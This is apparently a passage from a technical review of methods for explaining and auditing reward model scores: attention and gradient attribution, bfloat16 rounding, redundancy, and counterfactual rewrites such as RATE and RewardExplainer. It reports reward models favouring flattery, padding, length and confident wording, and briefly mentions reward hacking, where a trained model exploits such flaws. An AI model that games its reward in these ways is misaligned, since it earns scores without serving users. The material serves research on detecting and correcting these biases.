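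Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, developed a procedure for finding spurious correlations in text classifiers. They average each word's attention weight, signed by the predicted label, and put the result on a log scale. To penalize rare words, they then subtract λ / log(1 + cₜ), where cₜ is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 1.44λ and a word that occurs a thousand times loses 0.14λ. Next, they keep words that rank high on one dataset but low on another, since "Spielberg" may matter for film reviews but "terrible" should matter everywhere. Finally, they replace each remaining word with synonyms and keep it only if the classifier's accuracy changes enough.

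Human annotators then judged whether the words really determine the sentiment of the sentences. The share of the top 50 words that they considered shortcuts rose at each stage:

| Dataset | After averaging | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

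For the first two datasets, a list of the words with the highest average attributions was almost useless for finding shortcuts, and most of the improvement came from the stage that edited the text. Using integrated gradients instead of attention made little difference to the final lists (34 against 32 percent for film reviews, and 60 against 56 percent for businesses). The penalty did matter. Only 56 percent of the top 50 words stayed the same when λ went from 4 to 10, although Wang and colleagues call their method "not very sensitive" to λ.

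The comparison between datasets could fail for reward models. It relies on shortcuts being specific to one subject, but "Great question!" can open a reply about anything. If a reward model gives higher scores to replies with this phrase on every subject, this stage would classify the phrase as genuine and drop it from the list.

Position is another problem, as the false statements in essays showed. In an invented example, "Great question!" opens 120 of 2,000 responses and has an average attribution of 0.6 points, while other opening sentences average 0.5. Only 0.1 points are specific to the phrase. The rest may come from being first or from how the attribution method treats early tokens. Without this comparison, a developer might take the full 0.6 points as evidence of a shortcut.

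For phrases and sentences, the developer also has to decide how to allow for length. A sentence of 25 tokens with 0.04 points each has a larger total than a two-token opener with 0.3 points each (1.0 against 0.6), but a smaller average. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) compromises by dividing the total by the square root of the number of tokens, which gives 0.2 for the sentence and 0.42 for the opener. This method adds up absolute values, so it needs a separate measure of whether the token values in a segment have the same sign.

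The result is a hypothesis, which should be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Putting 'Great question!' in front of a response raises its score, whatever the prompt" specifies an edit and its expected effect, whereas "The model likes flattery" is too vague to test. The developer should test the hypothesis on responses not used in the search, because among thousands of words and phrases some will have high averages by chance. The test is a counterfactual edit. For example, *DynaCF* neutralises the style of a preferred response and measures how much the reward gap changes.

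## How reliable are attributions on long responses?

Many reward model experiments used very short texts. Christian and colleagues scored single tokens, and most of Riggs and Brinkmann's examples had fewer than 100 tokens. A detailed chatbot answer can have 2,000. Suppose such a response has 80 sentences and scores 10 points more than its blank version. The average token then accounts for 0.005 points and the average sentence for 0.125. Longer responses therefore require more measurements of smaller effects.

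### What each method costs

The table lists how many passes through the reward model each method needs for this response. The last column converts backward passes into an equivalent number of forward passes, using a measurement by Liu and colleagues in which a backward pass took 0.39 times as long as a forward pass. It was that fast because they computed gradients only for the embeddings, not the model's weights. They timed a short passage, so the ratio could be different for 2,000 tokens.

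| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Leave-one-out by sentence | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients, 500 steps | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Leave-one-out by token | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Removing every pair of sentences | 3,160 | 0 | 3,160 |

The table leaves out the one extra pass for scoring the intact response or the baseline. Fifty steps of integrated gradients take about as much compute as removing each sentence once, so compute is no reason to prefer either. Compute grows fastest for token-level leave-one-out, because doubling the length of the response doubles both the number of passes and the amount of text in each pass.

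A developer can avoid some of this work. In a causal model, removing sentence 60 doesn't affect the states of the tokens before it, so the developer can store those states and recompute only the rest. The developer can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs whose removal changed the score noticeably.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values together. They give each token a weight between 0 (present) and 1 (hidden from attention in every layer) and expand the model's output as a Taylor series in these weights around the intact text. One backward pass gives the first-order term for every token. They estimate the higher-order terms by differentiating the gradient again along random directions that involve all the tokens at once. If the terms shrink quickly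 enough, a condition they call stability, the number of evaluations needed for an error of ε is proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε and does not depend on the number of tokens.

The number of evaluations is independent of response length only while the allowed error, ε, stays fixed. To measure effects that average 0.005 points, a developer would want an error of perhaps 0.001. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 2,600 evaluations for that error, more than the 2,000 needed to test every token directly. An error of 0.1 requires only about 15 evaluations, so the method looks useful for finding a few tokens with large effects. Liaw and colleagues tested it on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a prompt divided into 12 chunks, and they acknowledge that testing each chunk directly may be faster at that size. They also ran the model at 64-bit precision, far higher than reward models normally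 use.

### Effects smaller than the rounding

Developers usually release and run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says the format has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, which leaves one for the sign. Seven mantissa bits allow 2⁷ = 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing between 8 and 16 is 8/128 = 0.0625. The spacing is 0.03125 between 4 and 8, and 0.125 between 16 and 32.

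The average token in the long response has an effect of 0.005 points, about a twelfth of the 0.0625-point spacing between bfloat16 values near 10. If the exact score is 10.020, bfloat16 rounds it to 10. Deleting an average token lowers the exact score to 10.015, which also rounds to 10, so the leave-one-out score is zero. If the exact score is instead 10.033, it rounds up to 10.0625. Deleting the same token gives 10.028, which rounds down to 10, so the leave-one-out score is 0.0625, more than twelve times too large. Here, every token with a true effect between 0.002 and 0.064 points gets exactly 0.0625. The heat map has two colours, and which tokens get which depends on how close the intact score is to a rounding boundary.

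The spacing depends on the size of the score, which preference training leaves arbitrary. Adding 7 to every score in the toy reward raises the full response's score from 5 to 12 and doubles the spacing at that score.

Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied the same problem in search models, including rerankers, which read a query and a document and return a relevance score. Rounding in bfloat16 gave many documents identical scores. For one reranker, a standard ranking measure could vary by 38 points on a 100-point scale depending on how the software ordered the tied documents. Converting the numbers to 32 bits just before the final scoring step reduced the variation to 1.2 points.

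The equivalent change in a reward model is to convert the hidden state h to 32 bits before the reward head. Converting the finished score doesn't help, because a score already rounded to 10.0625 stays at 10.0625. Even with a 32-bit reward head, h contains rounding errors from the layers below, so it is safer to run the whole network in 32 bits. A released bfloat16 model converts exactly, because every bfloat16 value can be represented in 32 bits. However, the developer is then explaining a slightly different model from the one that runs in training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a change of format alone shifts a language model's measured accuracy.

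Scores can also vary between runs. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains, the software may change the order when the batch shape changes. A developer who scores the intact response alone and the shortened versions in batches of 64 will therefore see small differences unrelated to the deleted words. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of a language model's top token varied with changes such as the batch size. Across four models, the standard deviation was 0.0022 to 0.0054 in bfloat16 and 0.0003 to 0.0008 in float16, a 16-bit format with three more significant bits. These are probabilities rather than rewards, so a developer has to measure the reward model's own noise by scoring the same response in several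 batch sizes. Leave-one-out scores no larger than the resulting spread can't be distinguished from noise.

This problem affects gradients less because they aren't computed by subtracting two nearly equal scores. Bfloat16 can represent a gradient of 0.00001 with about the same relative accuracy as a gradient of 1. But each operation still adds a relative error of up to 0.4 percent, and these errors build up over the layers.

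### More copies of the same information

Redundant sentences can get misleadingly low attributions even at higher precision. Suppose the long response names Canberra in 8 of its 80 sentences, and any one of them is enough to earn the full 4 points for a correct answer. Each of these sentences then has a leave-one-out score of zero and a Shapley value of 0.5, so all eight rank below "Great question!", which still gets its 1 point. Recovering the 4 points requires adding the eight Shapley values together or deleting all eight sentences at once. Testing the deletion of every pair of sentences takes 3,160 passes and still wouldn't reveal the 4 points, because at least six copies of the answer would remain each time.

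Long texts do seem to contain more of this kind of redundancy, although the best measurements come from language models' reasoning rather than from reward models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took reasoning traces that led to correct answers, deleted one step at a time, and called a step critical if deleting it changed the answer. Traces are longer for the competition problems in MATH-500 than for the school-level problems in GSM8K.

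| Model | GSM8K, steps per trace | GSM8K, critical steps | MATH-500, steps per trace | MATH-500, critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.0 | 0.0% | 21.3 | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.0 | 3.0% | 46.1 | 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 5.5 | 4.4% | 32.4 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 16.4 | 8.9% | 61.6 | 0.2% |

Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower shares on MATH-500 to each step being a smaller part of a longer trace. That can't fully explain the result for Qwen3, whose figures imply about 1.5 critical steps per trace on GSM8K and only 0.1 on MATH-500, so the number fell as well as the share. DeepSeek-R1 is a large exception to this tendency, since it shows the opposite pattern and accounts for 62 of the 80 critical steps on MATH-500.

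They also kept only part of each trace. For QwQ-32B, a judge could recover the answer every time from the last 5 percent. The model itself could reach the answer from the opening step alone in more than half of its traces. The second result is weaker evidence of redundancy, because the model also saw the problem and they did not test whether it could answer with no reasoning at all. A reward is also less clear-cut than a final answer, and deleting a step could lower the score without making the solution wrong.

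Redundancy can also distort the tests of attribution methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark for models that read documents as images. The benchmark finds the evidence for an answer by hiding one region of the page at a time, and drops ambiguous cases. It kept 68 percent of the questions whose evidence appeared once, but only 37 percent (11 of 30) of those with a second copy on the page. A method that can't handle copies will therefore look better on this benchmark than it would on ordinary documents. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds redundant text to language models' prompts and likewise finds that methods that measure the marginal effect of one piece of text then fail.

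### Checking the integral

Integrated gradients can divide credit among redundant sentences only if the numerical integral is accurate, and 50 steps may not be enough. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on language models. The completeness error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen needed more, for which the study used 1,000. The number can vary even within one experiment. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty to its prompt, used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

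The 5 percent tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for the completeness check is loose for long responses. For a 2,000-token response with a 10-point score difference, it allows an error of 0.5 points, which is the combined share of 100 average tokens. A response can therefore pass the check while many of its token attributions are wrong. Errors can also cancel. If the positive attributions should sum to 60 and the negative ones to −50, but a coarse integral gives 65 and −55, the total is still 10 and the check detects no error.

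For long responses, it is therefore better to double the number of steps and see whether the attributions of individual sentences change. Neither check would detect a problem with the blended inputs along the path, because the integral can be accurate even when those inputs are meaningless.

### What the end of a response already contains

A language model generates each sentence based on the earlier ones, so removing a sentence can disrupt many later ones or have little effect because later text repeats its content. If sentence 5 defines a variable that thirty later sentences use, deleting it makes all thirty hard to follow, and its leave-one-out score includes that damage. If sentence 5 works out a total and sentence 6 repeats it, deleting sentence 5 may change almost nothing. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* criticizes leave-one-out for the second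 reason, arguing that a passage that works out what the problem is asking can be essential to the solution, yet removing it rarely changes the answer while everything written after it stays in place.

Similarly, inside the network, the states at late positions already contain information from earlier tokens, so the final token can get much of that information from the last few sentences. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) examines this in a reward model. Zang trained Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference pairs about helpful and harmless chatbot replies, then divided each test sequence (prompt and response together) into ten equal stages.

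Attention grew fairly steadily from stage to stage when the reward model ranked a pair correctly, but jumped abruptly in the later stages when the model ranked a pair wrongly. Zang then masked the stages one by one from the front. Accuracy stayed about level at first and dropped sharply only after 80 percent of the sequence was masked.

Zang calls this "attention hacking" and interprets it as a result of causal attention, which Zang says keeps the reward model from using earlier tokens and makes it focus too much on later ones. This explanation doesn't fit how causal attention works. Causal attention only stops each token from attending to later tokens, so the final token can attend to the entire sequence.

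The masking result may have a simpler explanation. Masking the shared prompt removes nothing that distinguishes the two responses in a pair. If the prompt has 160 tokens and the response has 40, the first 80 percent of the sequence is prompt, and accuracy would start to fall exactly when the mask reached the response. Redundancy within the response could have the same effect. Masking from the back as well, or masking only the response, would help distinguish these explanations.

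The attention pattern is only correlated with mistakes, and late jumps could be a feature of difficult pairs rather than a cause of the mistakes. Zang's remedy trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller model that reads in both directions. This raised average accuracy over six test sets from 64.8 to 68.1 percent, but an extra training signal can help even if the reason for adding it is wrong.

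### Scoring segments instead of tokens

One remedy for tiny token effects is to compute attributions for larger pieces of text, as Cao and colleagues do when they switch to sentences for long responses. In the 2,000-token example, a sentence contributes 0.125 points on average, which is two steps of the bfloat16 grid. Measurements in bfloat16 are therefore still coarse, but an effect of that size is easy to measure in 32-bit precision. Leave-one-out can be applied to a sentence by removing all of it, while gradient methods also require a choice about how to combine the token attributions.

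*Segment-Level Attribution* does this for reasoning traces of language models. It starts a new segment wherever a paragraph opens with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and computes integrated gradients for the prediction of the correct answer. For a segment S with N tokens and attributions Aᵢ, it defines

strength(S) = Σ|Aᵢ| / √N

consistency(S) = |ΣAᵢ| / Σ|Aᵢ|.

Consistency is 1 if all the token attributions have the same sign and 0 if they cancel out completely. In the study, the strongest 30 to 40 percent of segments accounted for 80 percent of the total strength, in both correct and incorrect traces.

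The choice between signed and absolute sums can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, the opener's four token attributions add up to 1, the self-correction has eight tokens at +0.3 each and eight at −0.25 each, and the explanation has 100 tokens at +0.015 each. The self-correction ranks below the explanation by signed sum (0.4 versus 1.5) but above it by absolute sum (4.4 versus 1.5).

| Segment | Tokens | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Signed mean per token | Strength | Consistency |
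|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Self-correction | 16 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.025 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Explanation | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 1 |

The explanation ranks first by signed sum, the self-correction by absolute sum and the opener by mean. Only the signed sums preserve completeness, so they are the right choice for measuring how many points a passage accounts for. A developer can also merge two neighbouring segments by adding their signed sums. A large absolute sum with a small signed sum indicates that the passage contains strong effects in both directions, or a lot of noise.

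*Segment-Level Attribution* argues for absolute values over signed ones because the opening segments of a trace often have negative sums even though the later reasoning builds on them. Its comparison of the two supports this only weakly. Training a small model on the tokens with the highest absolute attributions gave an average accuracy of 46.1 percent, against 45.2 percent for signed attributions. One of the six benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer there moves the average by 0.56 points. With many answers sampled per problem, the gap was 0.5 points.

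The absolute sum of a segment's attributions grows with its length, even when the segment has no effect on the score. Suppose each token's attribution is pure error, either +0.02 or −0.02 at random. The absolute sum is 0.5 for 25 tokens and 2 for 100. The signed sum also tends to grow in size, but more slowly, because most of the errors cancel. Its typical size is 0.1 for 25 tokens and 0.2 for 100.

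Dividing by √N makes the noise in signed sums equal for all lengths, but it doesn't do this for absolute sums. As the meaningless segment grows from 25 tokens to 100, its strength rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and its consistency falls from about 0.2 to 0.1. *Segment-Level Attribution* selects segments with high strength and a consistency of at most 0.8, so both criteria favour long segments. The selected segments were longer than average, making up about 33 percent of the segments and 45 percent of the tokens. The study's explanation is that unimportant segments often repeat earlier text or break off early, but the bias in the formula would produce the same pattern.

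The limit on consistency would also be a mistake in a search for shortcuts. The study treats very high consistency as a sign of shallow text that a model shouldn't be trained on. But every token in "Great question!" could well raise a reward model's score, which would give the phrase a consistency of 1. The filter would then remove the phrase that the developer was trying to find.

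## How is the effect of a rewrite on the score measured?

To test what drives a reward model's score, researchers usually make a counterfactual edit to a response and score both versions. A good rewrite looks like an ordinary response, unlike text with words deleted or blanked out. It can also test features that have no particular location in the text, such as length, vagueness or tone.

The weak point is the rewriter, usually another language model. If a developer asks it to make an answer more formal, it may also correct the spelling, drop a caveat or add a sentence, and the difference in score then reflects the combined effect of all these changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal edit as the answer that would have resulted if one attribute had been different and everything else behind the answer had stayed the same. It describes producing such answers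 as intractable and uses language model rewrites as approximations.

Simple checks can remove the worst rewrites. *VoirDire* (2026), which tests AI judges with controlled rewrites, sets limits on word overlap and length that depend on the type of edit. It also instructs the rewriter to keep every fact, number, name and claim when shortening a business review. But inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the overlap or the length, so a rewrite could meet both limits and still reverse the meaning.

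### Sorting edits by whether the preference flips

Jiang and colleagues' contrastive explanations start from a pair of responses in which the reward model scores y₊ above y₋. GPT-4o rewrites both along 15 named attributes, such as correctness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, it first picks out the relevant words and then edits around them, making y₊ worse or y₋ better. This gives 30 rewrites per pair. Jiang and colleagues call a rewrite y₊′ of the higher-scoring response a counterfactual if

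r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋),

which means that the preference flips, and a semifactual if it doesn't. For the lower-scoring response, a counterfactual is a rewrite that scores above y₊.

They tested this on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. On the dataset about harmless replies, they found at least one flip on each side for 69 percent of the comparisons, compared with 22 percent when GPT-4o made random edits. On HelpSteer2, where responses average about 800 words, the figures were 33 and 4 percent.

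Counting how often each attribute's rewrite flips the preference gives a profile of the reward model. One result suggests that these profiles reflect real properties of the models. Of the three reward models tested, only one had harmlessness data in its training set. On the harmlessness comparisons, that model's preferences flipped most often when the rewrite made a good response more harmful, less sensitive or less neutral, or made it answer a question it had avoided. The individual rewrites also revealed a flaw in the same model. It gave a refusal to help with betting on dog fights a higher score after the rewriter made the refusal disrespectful to the user.

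Whether a preference flips also depends on how close the two scores were before the edit. If the responses score 3.7 and 1.2, an edit that lowers the better one's score by 2 points doesn't flip the preference. If they score 1.3 and 1.2, an edit that lowers it by 0.2 points does. Comparing attributes over the same pairs largely avoids this problem, but comparing flip rates between reward models or datasets doesn't. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that a semifactual edit can move the score either part of the way toward a flip or in the wrong direction.

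*DynaCF* records flips as well as the size of the change in the reward gap. Because the rejected response stays the same, its score cancels, and the change is simply

|r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₊′)|.

*DynaCF* uses an absolute value, so its measure doesn't show whether removing a bulleted list helped or hurt. It also sets its overall sensitivity score to zero when it has no valid rewrite of a response, so an untested pair gets the same score as one where style made no difference.

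Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used attribute-based edits to look for outright mistakes, such as a good response that scores below a bad one. The edits found bad responses that scored too high, but were poor at finding good responses that scored too low. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the edits not taking the particular reward model into account. A simpler reason may be that Jiang and colleagues' prompts make good responses worse on purpose, so a lower score is often correct. Pathmanathan and Huang's alternative builds a response token by token, picking tokens that lower the reward from those a well-behaved language model is likely to produce next. This finds more good responses that score too low, but it writes a new response instead of changing one feature, so it doesn't show which feature is responsible.

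### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for the rewriter's unwanted changes by rewriting each response twice. (The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator.) They want to know the average effect of an attribute,

E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))],

where y(1) and y(0) are the same response with and without the attribute. The naive estimate takes the average score of all responses in a dataset that have the attribute and subtracts the average score of those that lack it. This mixes the attribute's effect with that of anything correlated with it. If negative reviews also contain more typos, for example, a reward model that only dislikes typos will appear to dislike negativity.

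Write Re(y, 1) for the rewriter's version of y with the attribute and Re(y, 0) for its version without it. For a response that has the attribute, a single rewrite gives

r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0)),

while RATE uses

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

For a response that lacks the attribute, RATE uses r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). In either case, RATE no longer uses the original response's score. Both texts it compares have been through the rewriter, so if the rewriter always corrects typos, neither text has any. RATE averages these differences over all responses to get its estimate.

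Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked, as in this example:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

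With a single rewrite, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 points, all of it due to the typos. The RATE estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

The proof that RATE works needs two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that the score is a sum f(w, z) + g(ξ), where w is the attribute, z is everything the rewriter leaves alone and ξ is everything it might change by accident. The RATE difference is then

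f(1, z) + g(ξ₂) − f(0, z) − g(ξ₁),

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the first and second rewrite. By the first assumption they have the same distribution, so g(ξ₂) and g(ξ₁) are equal on average and cancel. What remains is f(1, z) − f(0, z), the effect of the attribute.

This also explains when a single rewrite is enough. Suppose the unwanted changes add ε points to the score of every rewritten response. The single-rewrite estimate is too high by ε for responses that originally lack the attribute and too low by ε for those that have it. In a balanced dataset, the two errors cancel in the overall average. They didn't cancel in the typo experiment because only one group had typos to correct.

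The correction also changes the estimates for real attributes. For several leading open reward models, Reber and colleagues found that the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They conclude that "length bias" may largely be an artefact of naive comparisons. They also list eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, with both rewrites of each and the ArmoRM scores, which mostly lie between 0.08 and 0.17. In these examples, the estimated effect of being longer averages 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how much of an apparent effect can come from a rewriter tidying up informal writing.

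Double rewriting doesn't cancel an error that appears in only one of the two rewrites, as another example from the paper shows. The original lists what a degree in criminal justice enables a graduate to do. GPT-4o made it negative by listing what the degree is *unable* to do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making it positive again brought the score back to 0.109. RATE therefore gives a sentiment effect of 0.070, but the negative version is also false. Because the positive rewrite doesn't share the falsehood, the first assumption is violated, and the 0.070 includes any effect the falsehood had on the score.

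The second assumption fails if the attribute matters more in some styles of writing than in others. Suppose "Great question!" adds 1 point to a sloppy answer but only 0.2 to a polished one. RATE compares two polished versions, so its estimate is 0.2 even for a dataset of sloppy answers. That estimate may suit a developer who uses the reward model to train a language model, because the language model's responses will also be polished.

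An effect of this kind isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may like the attribute too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected human judgements of pairs made by double rewriting, with three judgements per pair and 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The reward models tested preferred the more structured response 89.5 percent of the time, which on its own would have made structure look like one of the worst biases. But people mostly liked structure too, and the models contradicted the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they contradicted it more than half the time.

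### Testing a proposed cause in both directions

RATE measures an attribute that the developer has already chosen. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose the causes itself. It reads a prompt and two responses and describes what might have earned one of them the higher score, for example "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." He and colleagues then test each proposed cause m with two edits:

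- ADD puts m into the lower-scoring response and succeeds if the score rises.
- REMOVE takes m out of the higher-scoring response and succeeds if the score falls.

They count the cause as confirmed only if both edits succeed.

He and colleagues first train the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then sample several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, test them, and train the explainer to prefer causes that passed both tests over causes that didn't. The table shows the percentage of causes that passed on 300 new pairs, with three causes per pair. The trained explainer here is Qwen3-4B, which did best on FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM.

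| Source of the proposed causes | FsfairX, ADD | FsfairX, REMOVE | FsfairX, both | Skywork 1.7B, both | Mistral 7B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27 | 28 | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 44 | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Explainer, imitation only | 45 | 42 | 32 | 27 | 38 |
| Explainer, trained on test results | 65 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 43 |

Training on the test results clearly helped. The low figures for contrastive explanations are weaker evidence about Jiang and colleagues' method than they seem, because that method edits along every attribute and then checks which edits flip the preference. For this comparison, GPT-4o picked three attributes from a fixed list for each pair before any testing, so the 21 percent mostly reflects how well it guessed.

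A change of any size in the right direction counts as a success. If edits only moved the score up or down at random, they would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time. The trained explainer's 48 percent should therefore be compared with 25 percent rather than zero. The contrastive explanations did worse than chance on the single tests, probably because many of the chosen attributes didn't distinguish the two responses. The procedure makes no edit in those cases and seems to count them as failures, since the unrounded 27.44 percent is 247 out of 900.

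Requiring both tests to succeed gives some protection against a rewriter that raises the score of every text it edits. Suppose the cause contributes e points to the score and every rewrite adds ε points by accident. ADD then changes the score by e + ε, and REMOVE changes it by −e + ε. If e is zero and ε is positive, ADD succeeds but REMOVE fails. Both succeed only if e is larger than the absolute value of ε.

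This protection fails when the unintended change depends on the direction of the edit. Adding an example makes a response longer, and removing one makes it shorter. If the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, "gives an example" can pass both tests even if examples themselves have no effect on the score. Double rewriting has the same weakness.

Some of the edits in He and colleagues' examples changed more than they were supposed to. In one example, the proposed cause is that the response invites the user to say which type of wave they mean. The lower-scoring response ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The ADD edit replaced this odd question with a sensible one, and the score rose from −4.156 to −1.688. Some of that 2.5-point increase may come from removing the odd question. Removing the invitation from the higher-scoring response was a cleaner edit and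 lowered its score by only 0.3 points, from 4.625 to 4.312.

He et al. had two language models rate the quality of the rewrites for 50 pairs, and the average scores were above 9 out of 10. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites. They got better results by first having a model quote the words that express the cause and then editing around those words. This raised GPT-5-mini's average rating for REMOVE edits from 7.97 to 9.32.

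They also looked for biases among the confirmed causes from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. For the Mistral model, this produced six suspected shortcuts, including padding and overly decisive wording. They then trained each reward model further on pairs in which the worse response contained such a shortcut. For FsfairX, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) rose from 70.2 to 77.8 percent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8 percent, so the shortcuts account for about 3 of the 7.6 points.

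### What a failed test may mean

For the trained explainer on FsfairX, 48 percent of the causes passed both tests, 17 percent passed only ADD, 10 percent passed only REMOVE and 25 percent passed neither. A failure may mean that the explainer named the wrong cause, which is most plausible when both edits made the intended change but neither moved the score as expected.

A poor rewrite can also make a real cause fail the REMOVE test. If the cause adds 0.3 points and the rewriter's tidying adds 0.5, ADD raises the score by 0.8, but REMOVE also raises it by 0.2 instead of lowering it by 0.3. Scoring a rewrite that was meant to change nothing would reveal the 0.5 points added by tidying.

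The remaining possibility is that the effect depends on other parts of the response. The reward r = 4bc, for example, requires both a correct method and a correct result. Adding only the method to a response that has neither leaves the reward at 0, so ADD fails. Removing the method from the better response lowers the reward from 4 to 0, so REMOVE succeeds.

Redundancy produces the opposite pattern. In the toy reward, adding "The capital is Canberra." to "Great question!" raises the score by 4 points, but removing it from the full response doesn't change the score because the restatement remains. The REMOVE instructions from He and colleagues partly address this by requiring the rewriter to edit other passages that express the same cause. If the cause is "names the capital", a careful rewriter would remove both sentences, and the score would fall to 1.

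Interactions also mean that the effects of separate edits needn't add up to the reward gap. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a question about how many legs a MacBook has, and the two responses score 3.6 and −3.1, a gap of 6.7 points. Three separate ADD edits raised the lower score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points, or 12.8 in total, while the three REMOVE edits lowered the higher score by only 3.3 points in total. All three proposed causes involve explaining or clarifying what a MacBook is, so the ADD edits probably supplied much of the same information.

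### Controlled edits on current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled edits to test five reward models, four of them near the state of the art. The length test used school-level maths problems. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then rewrote the correct one to be two to three times longer with the same answer. The middle columns show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the loss of accuracy caused by starting the correct answer with an expression of doubt, which was measured in a separate test.

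| Reward model | Short correct solution (%) | Long correct solution (%) | Loss from hedging (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 |

The older model strongly favours long solutions. The four newer ones do worse when the correct solution is long, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers overcorrecting for the familiar length bias. On a broad benchmark, however, the newer models' scores still rise with response length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). The two results don't strictly conflict, because the benchmark covers far more than maths, but a developer who looked only at the correlations would conclude that all five models reward length.

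The long solutions may differ from the short ones in more than length. The rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, is a fairly small model and was asked to add explanation and context, which gave it many chances to introduce errors. Some of the lower accuracy could be a reasonable response to those errors. Rewriting the long solutions to be short again, as RATE does, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of errors.

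Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the length bias inside the models. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of long and short solutions, then removed that direction from the hidden state before the reward head. This raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long solutions from 56.2 to 75.5 percent. However, the direction comes from the same rewrites, so it may capture errors and style as well as length.

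The hedging test compares "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. It needs no rewriter, so nothing else can change by accident. On average, the doubtful wording reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues also report that all the models score wrong answers higher when they are stated directly than when they are hedged. This holds on average, but on one of the four datasets, the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6 percent of the time. Because the wording is fixed, the test covers only one phrase, and a different expression of doubt might have a different effect.

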